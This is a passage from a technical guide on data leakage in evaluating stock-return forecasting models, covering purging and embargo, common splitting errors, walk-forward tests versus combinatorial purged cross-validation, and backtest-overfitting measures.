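Real stocks also don't all respond equally to the market. If the market rises 4%, a stock that usually moves one and a half times as much gains 6% and beats the average by two points. On such dates, most of the volatile stocks beat the average. A model with a volatility feature can learn this from the training stocks and apply it to held-out stocks on the same dates, although the pattern reverses when the market falls.

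Stocks in the same sector also remain linked after accounting for the moves of all other stocks. Oh, González and Wang (2026), in *A Statistical Physics View of the S&P 500*, fitted a model of daily up and down moves from 1996 to 2026 that estimates how strongly each pair of stocks is linked, given the moves of all the others. Links within a sector were about 2.8 times as strong as links between sectors, and were especially strong within real estate and within energy. When they modelled how one day's moves relate to the next day's, the links were much less concentrated within sectors. The returns of sector peers are thus far more informative about a stock's return on the same day than about its return the next day, so they improve predictions more in a leaky test, where the training set includes peers' returns from the test dates, than in actual trading.

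In early 2026, the energy sector was up 35% for the year, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management notes that every stock in it was ahead of the index. A model trained on the relative labels of some energy stocks over those months could have labelled the rest correctly from their sector alone. Suppose instead that stocks in the same sector have a correlation of only 0.2 after the modeller subtracts the market average. Predicting that a stock will fall on the same side of the market average as the mean of nine sector peers would still be right about 62% of the time. Subtracting the sector average instead removes most of this correlation, but the model then predicts only which stocks will beat their own sector.

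### Leakage from other markets

Stocks in different indices are also linked. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on the history of other stock markets helps a model forecast a new one. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on two versions of a dataset. Nearly all of the 484 series in each version were unrelated to finance, but seven were stock indices, including Germany's DAX, Japan's Nikkei 225 and the Dow Jones. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019, before the COVID-19 crash, and in the other it ended in December 2020. Both models then forecast the S&P 500 in 2020, which neither had in its training data.

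The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, which change the random choices made during training. They compared the average distance between the forecast and the actual index.

| Period of 2020 | Stock data to 2019 | Stock data to 2020 | Runs in which the later data helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 May | 216.9 | 190.2 | 8 of 10 |
| After 1 May | 108.3 | 108.7 | 6 of 10 |

The model with overlapping dates was about 12% closer during the crash, and 37% closer in its best run. Only 1,600 of its roughly 206,000 training observations were overlapping stock data. After 1 May, results varied widely between runs, and the two models did equally well on average.

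The mechanism is probably the same one that links neighbouring rows. In early 2020 the S&P 500's recent history resembled the DAX's, and the model had been trained on what the DAX did next, so it could use the resemblance without a date feature. A similar history was less useful when no single shock was driving all the markets.

The experiment is limited because its ten runs differ only in their random seeds, so they all cover a single crash and a single test index. The Dow Jones also consists of large US companies that are nearly all in the S&P 500, so part of the advantage may come from the Dow being nearly a copy of the test series. This overlap makes the experiment a good model of a common mistake, since few researchers would check for it, but a weaker test of how much information one country's market contains about another's.

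Meyer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid that found a cleaner and larger effect. A model trained on bus, road and train traffic, but not on the metro, forecast metro use in 2024. Its average error was 439 when the training data stopped at the start of the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the data ran through it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the test series, so the effect is close to the largest that such leakage can produce. In the S&P 500 experiment, by contrast, stock indices made up a tiny part of the data.

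### Pretrained forecasting models

These results matter most for time series foundation models. Developers train these models on very large collections of series from many fields, and users can then apply them to new series without further training. Even if a user splits the data correctly and the developer's data contain none of the test stocks, the score can still be inflated when the developer's data include other stocks, indices or economic series from the test period.

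Checking the list of training series therefore isn't enough, and even that is difficult. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never been used to train any model. Developers rename, rescale and resample datasets as they pass them on, so the same series can appear under several names. A weekly version of a stock index in the training data also overlaps with a daily version in the test set, although some developers treat the two as independent.

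Nobody has yet measured how much the leak between correlated series raises the scores of large pretrained models. Meyer and colleagues expect these models to be more susceptible than their small transformer, since they can memorise more and their training data are more likely to include something related to the test. Some evidence comes from comparing two versions of the pretrained model Moirai, one of which had some of the test data in its training set. That version's average percentage error was lower by 4 points at the small model size, 13 at the medium size and 34 at the large size. But the versions also differed in the rest of their training data, and exact copies of the test data are a much stronger leak than correlated series.

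As a remedy, Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on observations from after the latest date in the training data of any model under comparison. In the running example, a model with training data up to day 2,000 can be tested only on forecasts made from day 2,000 onwards, whichever stocks that data covered. The yearly retraining by Rahimikia and colleagues meets the same condition.

A strict cutoff leaves little test data for a new model. If its training data ended three months ago, about 63 trading days have passed, and only three non-overlapping 20-day returns fit in that time. Adding more stocks helps, but not in proportion to their number, because their returns all cover the same three periods.

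## Purging and embargo, step by step

Under a contiguous split, training labels overlap test labels only near the edges of the test block. Purging deletes the training rows whose labels overlap test labels. An embargo also deletes a stretch of training rows just after the test block. López de Prado named both steps and proposed them together to repair cross-validation on financial data.

### The procedure

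1. For every row, store the days on which its label starts and ends, which are days t + 1 and t + 20 for a 20-day forward return on day t. A triple-barrier label ends on the day it was decided.
2. Choose an unbroken run of dates as the test block and put every stock's rows on those dates into the test set.
3. Find the test span, which runs from the earliest label start to the latest label end among all test rows. If the labels vary in length, the latest end may not belong to the last row.
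4. Purge: delete every training row whose label span meets the test span.
5. Embargo: move the end of the test span later by the chosen number of days and delete the training rows after the block whose labels start inside the longer span.

For step 4, López de Prado counts a training label as overlapping a test label if it starts within the test label, ends within it, or encloses it. If the training label runs from day a to day b and the test label from day c to day d, the three conditions together are equivalent to a ≤ d and c ≤ b.

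When labels vary in length, a training label can enclose a test label. Suppose a training label runs from day 995 to day 1,015, and a test label starts on day 1,001 and ends on day 1,004, when the price hits a barrier. Neither end of the training label falls within the test label, so code that compares pairs of labels and checks only those two ends would keep the training row, even though its label covers the test label's entire period.

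### The running example

The test block covers days 1,001 to 1,500. Its first label starts with the return of day 1,002, and its last label ends with the return of day 1,520. Purging removes the training rows for days 982 to 1,000, whose labels include the return of day 1,002, and those for days 1,501 to 1,519, whose labels start by day 1,520. An embargo of 1% of the 2,500 days removes another 25 days.

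| Days | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–981 | training | the last label ends with the return of day 1,001 |
| 982–1,000 | purged | labels share 1 to 19 daily returns with the label of day 1,001 |
| 1,001–1,500 | test | |
| 1,501–1,519 | purged | labels share 19 to 1 daily returns with the label of day 1,500 |
| 1,520–1,544 | embargo | no shared returns, but features still reach into the test period |
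| 1,545–2,500 | training | |

The modeller deletes 63 days, or 6,300 rows, which is about 3% of the 200,000 training rows.

These numbers come from counting shared daily returns. López de Prado's definition of overlap is slightly wider, because a label there runs from the price on day t to the price on day t + 20, including both ends. The label of day 981 then ends at the closing price of day 1,001, where the first test label begins. Day 981 is therefore also removed from the training set, as is day 1,545 at the far end of the embargo.

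Two labels that share a price but no return are independent if returns are pure noise. In real data, a closing price that is slightly too high raises the return that ends there and lowers the one that starts there, which links the two labels weakly. Software differs on whether to purge such labels. *4Cast Lab* (2026), the description of an open-source forecasting application, recommends purging h − 1 rows for a horizon of h, which matches the 19 days above. The example in temporalcv's *Financial Cross-Validation*, the manual of a Python package, purges five rows for a five-day return. Purging h rows removes only 200 extra rows here, so the choice matters little.

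Purging by date removes the rows of all 100 stocks on the deleted dates. When the test block contains every stock, purging each stock against its own test rows would delete the same rows. But if the modeller tests on only 20 stocks and purges only those, the other 80 stay in the training set on every test date, and the model can learn from their returns how the market moved.

### What the embargo guards against

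On day 1,001 a trader can know every label up to day 981. Training on those labels gives the model no information the trader would lack, so López de Prado puts no embargo before the block. After the block, however, the label for day 1,520 shares no daily return with any test label, but the 60-day average in the same row covers days 1,461 to 1,520, whose returns all enter test labels.

If returns were pure noise, training on day 1,520 would do no harm, because its label consists of later returns that are unrelated to anything in the test period. In Li's simulation on random returns, five-fold cross-validation with a 20-day purge on each side and no embargo gave an information coefficient of zero.

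Trends and other conditions in real markets can last longer than the labels' windows. Suppose energy stocks rally from day 1,480 to day 1,560. A training row from day 1,520 has the features of a stock in the middle of a rally and the label "up", because the rally continued. A test row from day 1,500 has similar features and is also labeled "up". The model can learn from the training row that such features go with rising prices and apply this to the test row, although on day 1,500 nobody knew that the rally would last. Volatility also comes in clusters, so a model with a volatility feature could learn what a period was like in the same way. The embargo makes the nearest later training rows less similar to the test rows.

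An embargo cannot remove everything a model learns from the future. If the training set includes days 1,545 to 2,500, the model still learns what kind of market followed the test block. Li shows that a gap between training and test data helps only against dependence that fades with time, and that lasting changes in the market require a test that trains only on past data.

### Older versions of the same idea

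Statisticians deleted the neighbours of test points from the training set long before these methods reached finance. In 1994, Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation, which tests on one observation at a time and leaves out the h observations on each side of it. They suggested making h a fixed proportion of the series length (*Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, 2023). They also added a correction term to the score. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports simulations in which this term matters when h is a sizeable share of a small sample.

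Racine's hv-block version (2000) tests on 2v + 1 neighbouring observations and keeps the gap of h on both sides. With v = 0 it is the same as h-block. With v = 250, the test block in the running example would be 501 days long, almost the same as above. But the method moves this block forward one day at a time, so it needs 2,000 training runs, while five-fold cross-validation needs five.

Racine expected hv-block to be consistent, meaning that with enough data it would almost surely choose the right model from a list. In his experiments it did much better than h-block and ordinary cross-validation. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) disputes the theoretical argument, which needs a balanced design where every pair of observations appears together in the same number of test sets. In hv-block, neighbouring days share many test sets and distant days share none. The objection removes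 the proof of consistency but does not affect the experimental results.

Both methods use a single gap to cover every kind of dependence. Purging separately handles label overlap, which the modeller can calculate exactly from the return horizon. Only the embargo then requires a judgement about how long other dependence in the data lasts.

### How long the embargo should be

López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1% of the number of dates and says that this is often enough to prevent all leakage. The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on the length of the sample, which is unrelated to how long returns or features stay similar. Ten years of daily data give an embargo of 25 days and twenty years give 50, even if the features and labels are the same. In the running example, 25 days is too short for the slowest feature, a 60-day average. In the first training row after the embargo, on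 day 1,545, that average covers days 1,486 to 1,545, and 35 of those 60 returns also enter test labels.

Li sets the total gap between test and training rows at the horizon plus two or three times the memory of the data. Memory can be measured, for example, as the time it takes a feature's correlation with its own past to fall by half. For the 60-day average on pure noise, this is 30 days, so with a 20-day horizon the gap is 80 to 110 days, and the embargo after the purge is 60 to 90 days. If the correlation keeps halving at the same pace, a quarter of it remains after two such periods and an eighth after three. The modeller has to estimate the memory and should include volatility, which often has a longer memory than returns.

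A third approach is to add up every stretch of data that a feature or label can use. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, forecasts which of 350 US stocks will soon enter a period of explosive price growth, as defined by a statistical test. The features look back up to 60 days and the label looks ahead up to 20. Confirming that a period has started takes another seven days, which are easy to miss because they are not part of the stated horizon. This is because the test result must persist for at least five days, and interruptions of up to two days don't count. The gap must therefore exceed 87 days, and Singh uses 140.

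Without a confirmation period, this sum is 80 days for the running example. The table shows the three rules applied to the end of the test block.

| Rule | Embargo after the purge | Training resumes on day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sample | 25 days | 1,545 |
| Horizon plus 2–3 times the memory | 60–90 days | 1,580–1,610 |
| Horizon plus longest feature window | 60 days | 1,580 |

The sum of the horizon and the feature window is the best starting point for the embargo, because the modeller already knows both numbers from building the data. Raising the embargo from 25 to 60 days removes 3,500 rows here, less than 2% of the training set. A modeller with ten years of daily data can easily accept this loss.

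Purging and embargo delete more dates when a split has many edges. Li estimates the total as k(2H + h)/T, where k is the number of test blocks, H the horizon, h the embargo and T the number of dates, and recommends keeping it far below one. For five blocks and a 60-day embargo it is 0.2. This is the sum over all five training runs, so each run loses only about 4% of the dates. If one test set consists of several separate blocks, as in combinatorial purged cross-validation, a single run loses the dates around all of them.

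Features that change very slowly are harder to handle. If a valuation ratio's autocorrelation takes a year to halve, the gap would need to be two or three years, which is longer than the test block. A 60-day embargo would reduce the similarity between training and test data only a little, so it is safer to train only on dates before the test block.

The modeller should fix the length of the gap before seeing any scores, so that choosing it doesn't add to the bias from repeated trials. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) includes this rule in its protocol, with a gap at least as long as the horizon.

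### Gaps before the test block

Some researchers also leave a longer gap before the test block than purging requires. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of stock ranking, trains each run on 500 days, chooses settings on the next 60, discards 20 and tests on the following 125. The stated reason for the gap is that the features look back up to 20 days, so the inputs for the first test days would otherwise overlap the preceding data.

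By López de Prado's argument, it is harmless for test inputs to reach back into the training period, because a trader's inputs do too. A gap longer than the purge makes the model more out of date than a trader's would be. Singh leaves 140 days before a validation block of 126 days and another 140 days after it, so the training data end more than a year and a half before the test begins. But Singh also wants the blocks to be nearly independent so that certain statistical guarantees hold. A modeller who only wants to know how a trader would have done needs no gap beyond the purge.

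The word "embargo" also has different meanings. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* puts its 20-day embargo before the test block, where López de Prado would put none. Wong and Barahona (2023), in *Robust Incremental Learning Pipeline for Temporal Tabular Ranking Task*, use "data embargo" for the fixed delay until a label becomes known, which is the label's horizon. A reader who finds "20-day embargo" in a paper therefore has to check which rows the researchers deleted.

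### Weekly dates at Numerai

The historical data for Numerai's tournament contain one date per week. A label of 20 trading days covers four weeks, and one of 60 covers twelve. Numerai advised participants who want labels that don't overlap to keep every 4th date for 20-day labels and every 12th for 60-day labels. Participants who keep all the dates have to purge carefully instead.

Numerai's ready-made files also need a purge. According to its *v6.0 Dataset*, released in October 2026, the training file ends on 28 December 2018 and the validation file starts on 4 January 2019. Numerai now uses a 60-day label by default, so the label of the last training date runs into late March 2019 and shares eleven of its twelve weeks with the label of the first validation date. A participant who trains on the first file and scores on the second should drop either the last eleven training dates, from 19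 October 2018 onwards, or the first eleven validation dates. The effect on the average score is probably small, because the validation file covers almost eight years, but it could be larger for someone who uses only the first year to choose a model.

The cross-validation code for these data in *utils plus* sets the gap to 12 dates for every label, whether it covers 20 or 60 days. This ends the overlap between 60-day labels, with one date to spare, but not the overlap between features computed over long windows. Numerai documents that the Signals version of the data includes each stock's return over the past 52 weeks. Adding that window to the 12-week horizon would give a gap of 64 weeks.

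In the forum thread *Era Purging to minimize data leakage between train/val/test*, participants discussed how to tell whether such a gap is necessary. The dates were monthly at the time and the labels didn't overlap, but participants worried about company accounts, which change only once a quarter. One suggested running cross-validation with and without an embargo and trusting the lower score. Another pointed out that models may do worse on distant dates because the market has changed. A difference between the two scores can therefore come from leakage or from market change, but trusting the lower score is sensible in both cases.

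### News and text features

When features come from news, dates don't reliably show overlap. Zhang and Zhang note that people discuss an earnings announcement for two or three days, and later posts describe how the market reacted. A merger can stay in the news for months. News about one company can also give clues about another, as news of Intel's earnings did for its competitor AMD some days later.

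Suppose a company in the running example announces a merger on day 1,490 and the press covers it until day 1,600. Training resumes on day 1,545 after a 25-day embargo. Articles from the following weeks may mention that the share price jumped on the announcement, so the training set describes a price movement that the model has to predict in the test block. A headline that a stock surged 5% can even state the label.

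Zhang and Zhang recommend putting all posts about one event in the same fold, splitting the data only forward in time, and filtering texts by exact timestamps. For a contiguous split, the modeller can store each event's first and last day and treat this period like a label span, deleting any later training row whose event began before the test block ended. Spillover between companies is harder to catch because the modeller has to know which companies an event affects. A forward-only test avoids this problem for later articles because it never trains on them.

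### Common coding errors

The most damaging error is probably counting rows instead of dates. The "gap" setting in scikit-learn's `sklearn.model_selection.TimeSeriesSplit` removes that many rows between the training and test sets. This is correct for a single series, which has one row per date. In the running example, sorted by date, a gap of 19 removes only 19 of the 100 stocks on day 1,000 and leaves every other row from days 982 to 1,000 in the training set. The gap should be 1,900 rows, which is 19 dates times 100 stocks.

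Multiplying by the number of stocks works only if every stock has a row on every date. The code of EvalML, an automated machine learning library, scales the test size this way. Index membership changes, so it is safer to split the list of unique dates and then look up the rows. The walk-forward splitter documented in *API* does this when the user supplies a date for each row, but otherwise it treats each row as a separate time step. Omitting the dates therefore turns a 19-day gap into a 19-row gap without an error message. The temporalcv manual describes its purge setting as a number of samples in one place and a number of days in another, which could lead to the same mistake. An embargo given as a percentage is less prone to this error, since 1% of 250,000 date-sorted rows is still 25 days.

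A milder mistake is to confuse calendar days with trading days. Twenty calendar days contain only about 14 trading days, so a purge of that length leaves about five dates whose labels overlap the test set. In weekly data, entering 20 for a 20-day label removes too much, deleting 20 weeks when four would be enough.

Another error is to purge only one side of the test block. Code written for walk-forward tests deletes only the rows before the block, because no training rows come after it. If the modeller reuses that code for cross-validation, the row of day 1,501 stays in the training set, although its label shares 19 of 20 daily returns with the label of day 1,500, the last test row. An embargo can partly hide this mistake. If the code counts a 25-day embargo from the last test row instead of from the end of its label, it deletes days 1,501 to 1,525. The first 19 of those days should have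 been purged anyway, so only six days of actual embargo remain.

Modellers also purge the final test but forget to purge the split they use for tuning. Suppose they choose the depth of a decision tree by shuffled cross-validation within the training set, then score the chosen tree on a correctly purged test block. The leak in the tuning step makes the deepest tree look best, so they choose a needlessly bad model, although its final score is not inflated.

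Every split therefore needs its own purge. If the modeller tunes on days 782 to 981 of the running example, they have to drop days 763 to 781 from the training set for that step. *4Cast Lab* applies the same gap before each validation fold as before the test set, but the user has to switch it on. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* chooses settings on the days directly after the training days, and a design like that needs a purge between the two periods whenever labels cover several days.

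*KellyBoost* (2026), a method for building portfolios with decision trees, carefully combines the steps. To choose settings, it tests on single rows, purges the h − 1 rows before each one and embargoes the 60 rows after it. It uses these scores only to rank the settings, because the training data still include later dates. Its reported performance comes from a separate period of more than 13 years, in which each model trains only on rows whose labels were complete on the day of the decision.

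## Choosing between walk-forward tests and purged cross-validation

Even after purging and an embargo, a cross-validated model still trains on data from after the test period, which no trader can do. A walk-forward test avoids this, but it scores fewer dates and trains its models on less data. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), a paper on validating trading signals, describes walk-forward analysis as the gold standard. López de Prado finds the main argument for it weak and proposes combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) instead. The two methods measure different things, so the choice depends on what the modeller wants to know.

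### Rehearsing real use

López de Prado says one strength of a walk-forward test is that a trader can reconcile its results with paper trading, which means running the strategy on live prices without real money.

A walk-forward test still needs a gap of about one horizon before each test block, because the latest training labels are not yet complete when the block begins. *ORCA* (2026), a system that forecasts market rallies and crashes, trains on three years of data, leaves a gap of ten trading days to match its ten-day horizon, and tests on six months. The researchers repeat this for eight separate test periods.

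Results for individual periods matter as much as their average. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) compares neural networks with a forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's. In the second half of 2024, the larger network had a typical error of 1.997, slightly better than the no-change forecast's 2.000. It was slightly worse in the first half of 2025, at 2.012 against 2.006, and clearly worse in the second half, at 3.049 against 3.007. The gain in 2024 was too small to distinguish from chance, but a researcher who tested only that period could have reported an improvement.

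### How CPCV builds its paths

In CPCV, the modeller divides the dates into N unbroken blocks and tests on every combination of k blocks. With six blocks and two tested at a time, there are 15 combinations. For each one, the modeller trains a model on the other four blocks, after purging and embargoing around the test blocks.

Each block is in the test set for five of the 15 splits, so it receives five sets of forecasts from five different models. Joining one set per block gives a path, which is a complete backtest over all dates. The number of paths is

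$$\varphi = \frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k} = \frac{2}{6} \times 15 = 5.$$

The table shows how López de Prado assembles them. Each entry names the two blocks that the model did not train on.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 6 |
| Path 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Path 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 3, 6 |
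| Path 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Path 5 | 1, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 6 | 4, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |

Path 1 takes its forecasts for blocks 1 and 2 from the model trained without those two blocks, its forecasts for block 3 from the model trained without blocks 1 and 3, and so on. The modeller computes a Sharpe ratio for each path and gets a distribution instead of a single number.

More blocks give many more paths. With 16 blocks and eight tested at a time, there are 12,870 splits and 6,435 paths. But the blocks are shorter, about 156 days each in the running example. If test and training blocks alternate, a training block between two test blocks loses 79 days at its start to a 19-day purge and a 60-day embargo, and 19 days at its end to another purge, leaving 58 days. With six blocks of about 417 days, a split loses at most 196 days, or 12% of its training data.

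### López de Prado's objections to walk-forward tests

López de Prado objects that a walk-forward test covers a single sequence of events, so a modeller who tries enough strategies will find one that performs well on it by chance. CPCV helps less with this than one would expect from the number of paths, because the paths are far from independent. All five paths above cover the same stocks on the same days, and any two models that forecast the same block share three of their four training blocks.

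The spread across paths measures how much the result depends on the choice of training data, not how much it would vary in a different market history, which is usually the larger uncertainty. For example, a rule that buys every stock whose 20-day average return is positive has nothing to fit, so all five paths are identical. Their spread is zero, although nobody knows how the rule will do next year.

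López de Prado also objects that walk-forward results depend on the order of events. He imagines a stock strategy that starts in January 2007. The rallies and sell-offs up to March 2009 teach it to avoid strong bets on the market's direction, and the long rally that follows teaches it to buy. If the same data were run backward from 2017 to 2007, the result would be very different, because the strategy would have learned from the long rally before it reached the crash.

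Defenders of walk-forward tests reply that predicting the past is too easy for a model trained on the future. López de Prado argues that backward tests should then consistently beat forward ones, and he says they don't, though he gives no figures. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that cross-validation is free of the problem, because a backward test trains only on dates after the test, while cross-validation trains on dates on both sides of it. Walk-forward results also depend on the order of events, which is partly realistic because a trader lives through them in one order. This dependence is a good reason not to treat one walk-forward result as typical, but a weaker reason to replace the walk-forward test with one that no trader could have run.

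The last objection is that early forecasts come from models with little training data. In the running example, the model for the first test block trains on 981 days, and the model for the last on 1,981. Li points out that this usually makes the score too low, because the trader's final model will train on all the data. Short training histories also favour simple models in comparisons, because complex models tend to gain more from extra data.

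Li suggests reporting each test block's score next to the size of its training set, so that readers can see whether scores rise with more data. In a real market, the later blocks also cover different conditions, which makes any such trend hard to interpret. Some researchers instead fix the training length and drop the oldest data at each step. This makes the models comparable with one another, but they all train on less data than the modeller has.

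### Li's inequality

Li proves that no splitting scheme can have large training sets, test most of the dates and train only on the past, all at once. For a sample of T dates, the proof uses three shares:

- α is the share of the dates in the smallest training set of any run.
- β is the share of the dates that some run tests.
- Λ is the share of the dates that a run trains on although they come after its first test date. If the runs differ, Λ is the largest value.

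For every scheme,

$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda.$$

Let p be the earliest date in any test set, and let q be the share of dates before p. No test date comes before p, so β is at most 1 − q. In the run that tests p, training dates before p make up at most a share q of all dates. The training share is at least α, so at least α − q must come from after p, and Λ is at least α − q. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

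The table applies it to the running example, ignoring the few days that purging removes.

| Scheme | Runs | α | β | α + β | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final 500 days as test set | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Walk-forward, three blocks | 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Purged five-fold | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| CPCV, two of six blocks | 15 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

All four reach the limit exactly. In five-fold cross-validation, the run that tests days 1 to 500 trains entirely on later days, which gives the value of 0.80. A walk-forward test that starts with 1,000 training days can test only the remaining 1,500. Starting the test earlier would raise β and lower α by the same amount. The gap before each block makes the tradeoff slightly worse, because the first model trains on 981 days instead of 1,000.

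The amount of future data doesn't determine how much harm it does. Shuffled and contiguous five-fold cross-validation have the same α, β and Λ, but in Li's simulation only the shuffled version gave a high false score. What matters is how close the future training data are to the test dates. Li shows that the resulting bias in the average loss is at most

$$2M\,\beta_{\text{mix}}(\delta),$$

where M is the largest possible loss on one forecast, δ is the number of days from the test date to the next training date, and β_mix(δ) measures how strongly the data up to one day depend on data at least δ days later. It is zero if they are independent. If it fell to 0.005, the bias in accuracy could be at most one percentage point, since a forecast is either right or wrong and M is 1.

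Purged cross-validation can work because it keeps future training data at a distance from the test dates, even though it uses as much future data as the plain version. A wider gap leaves less data for training. A run that trains on 80% of 2,500 days can leave at most 500 days between a test date and the next training date. When dependence in the data lasts for a large fraction of a block, the modeller has to choose between deleting most of the training set and keeping the leak.

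### What purging cannot repair

Suppose in the running example stocks with high 60-day returns tend to keep rising until day 1,400 and to fall back after that. Volatility also rises on day 1,400, and the model has a volatility feature. In purged cross-validation with a 60-day embargo, the model that forecasts days 1,001 to 1,500 also trains on days 1,580 to 2,500. It can learn from those later days that high past returns predict a fall when volatility is high, and it applies this correctly to the last 100 days of the test block.

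A trader on day 1,401 would have known only the old pattern and would have lost money. The walk-forward score includes that loss, because its model trained on days 1 to 981. A longer embargo doesn't help, since the new pattern lasts until the end of the data.

Li treats changes in the data's behaviour over time as a separate problem from dependence. If data were completely independent from day to day but their behaviour changed at some point, β_mix would be zero and the cross-validated score would still be misleading. Such a score shows how well a type of model can fit a period once its conditions are known, but it does not show that someone could have traded on the model at the time.

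Walk-forward tests also have a weakness. In the running example, they never test the first 1,000 days, so they can't show how the model performs in conditions that occurred only then. Li gives a lower bound on the resulting uncertainty. Suppose two markets look identical on the tested dates, but the model's accuracy on the untested dates is five points higher in one than in the other. With 40% of the dates untested, the model's average accuracy over the whole period differs by two points between the markets, so any estimate of that average must be wrong by at least one point in one of them.

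Li recommends purged cross-validation or CPCV for comparing and tuning models when market conditions seem stable, and an expanding walk-forward test for estimating live performance. This division seems right. Most published accuracies are implicit claims about live performance, which a purged cross-validation score alone does not support.

### Two measures of overfitting

Neither scheme protects against trying many strategies and reporting the best. Two measures estimate how much of a result comes from that search.

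The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the chance that the strategy with the best past results will perform below the median candidate on new data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate it from the daily profits of every strategy the researcher tried. They divide the days into 16 blocks and take each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight of them. For each choice, they find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on those eight blocks and rank it against the other strategies on the remaining eight. The estimated PBO is the share of these choices in which it ranks below the median. The method resembles CPCV but recombines existing results instead of retraining models.

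If past results are uninformative, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) should be around 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting strategies with a PBO above 5%. In one of their examples, the selected strategies had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the selection half, but about 78% of them lost money on the other half, and the PBO was 74%. For a real investment strategy, the loss rate was 3% and the PBO was 4%. Values above 50% can be partly due to the method itself, because if all the candidates did about equally well over the full period, the one that did best on half of the days must have done worse than the others on the rest.

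The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, is the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds what luck alone would give the best of N independent trials. That benchmark is

$$SR^* = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right],$$

where V is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratios across trials, γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

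$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR} - SR^*)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\widehat{SR}+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right),$$

where $\widehat{SR}$ is the measured Sharpe ratio per day, T is now the number of daily returns, γ₃ is their skewness and γ₄ their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are. Skewness and kurtosis are 0 and 3 for a normal distribution.

Suppose a strategy earned a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.8, or 0.05 per day, over the 1,500 walk-forward days of the running example. If the modeller tried no other strategy, the benchmark is zero, and the probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is positive is about 97%. If it was the best of 100 strategies, the benchmark is 2.53 standard errors, equivalent to a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.04, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 28%.

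The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) and the deflated Sharpe ratio both depend on honest reporting of the trials, and neither can detect leakage. A model that copies neighbouring labels under a shuffled split will appear to make money in every block, so it ranks near the top in both halves of the PBO procedure and easily passes the deflated Sharpe test. A low PBO is evidence against overfitting in the strategy search only if the test that produced the profits was sound.

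### Evidence from a simulated market

In a 2024 article in *Knowledge-Based Systems*, Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco compared the main schemes, including combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV), on synthetic data. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* summarises their conclusion as being that CPCV is better at limiting the risk of overfitting, while walk-forward testing remains the industry standard for simulating trading realistically.

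Researchers can compare the schemes on synthetic data, where they know which strategies have real skill, and count how often each scheme approves one that has none. They can't do this with real prices because nobody knows which strategies have skill.

But a simulated market also follows rules that its designers chose. If those rules stay the same, training on later dates reveals nothing that the earlier dates don't contain, and the main drawback of cross-validation disappears. Even a simulator that switches between calm and turbulent periods repeats the same kinds of period, so a long enough history contains all of them. The result is therefore good evidence for using CPCV to choose between strategies in fairly stable conditions, but much weaker evidence that a CPCV score predicts live results when the market does something new.

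### When plain cross-validation is enough

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo proved in 2018 that ordinary k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. If a series' recent values capture all the past information useful for prediction, the remaining errors are uncorrelated from day to day, so neighbouring training rows don't help predict the error in a test row.

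The result does not carry over to a panel of stocks, even with next-day labels, because randomly splitting the rows can still leak information between the training and test sets through correlated stocks on the same day.

### Separating tuning from the final test

Any leak that remains in a test does more damage when the modeller uses that test to choose between models. Suppose a shallow tree has a true accuracy of 52% and can't exploit the leak, while a deep tree has a true accuracy of 50% and gains four points from it. The modeller sees 52% for the shallow tree and 54% for the deep tree, and picks the deep tree even though only the shallow tree has real skill.

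With hundreds of configurations, the winner's accuracy is inflated by close to the largest amount for any of them, even if the average inflation is small. A leak that seems tolerable for one fixed model may therefore not be tolerable for tuning.

Li therefore recommends nesting, with an inner test for choosing settings and an outer test, strictly forward in time, that plays no part in any choice. For the first walk-forward block of the running example, the steps are:

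1. Take days 1 to 981 as the training data.
2. Choose the tree depth by purged cross-validation within those days.
3. Train a tree of that depth on all 981 days.
4. Score it on days 1,001 to 1,500.

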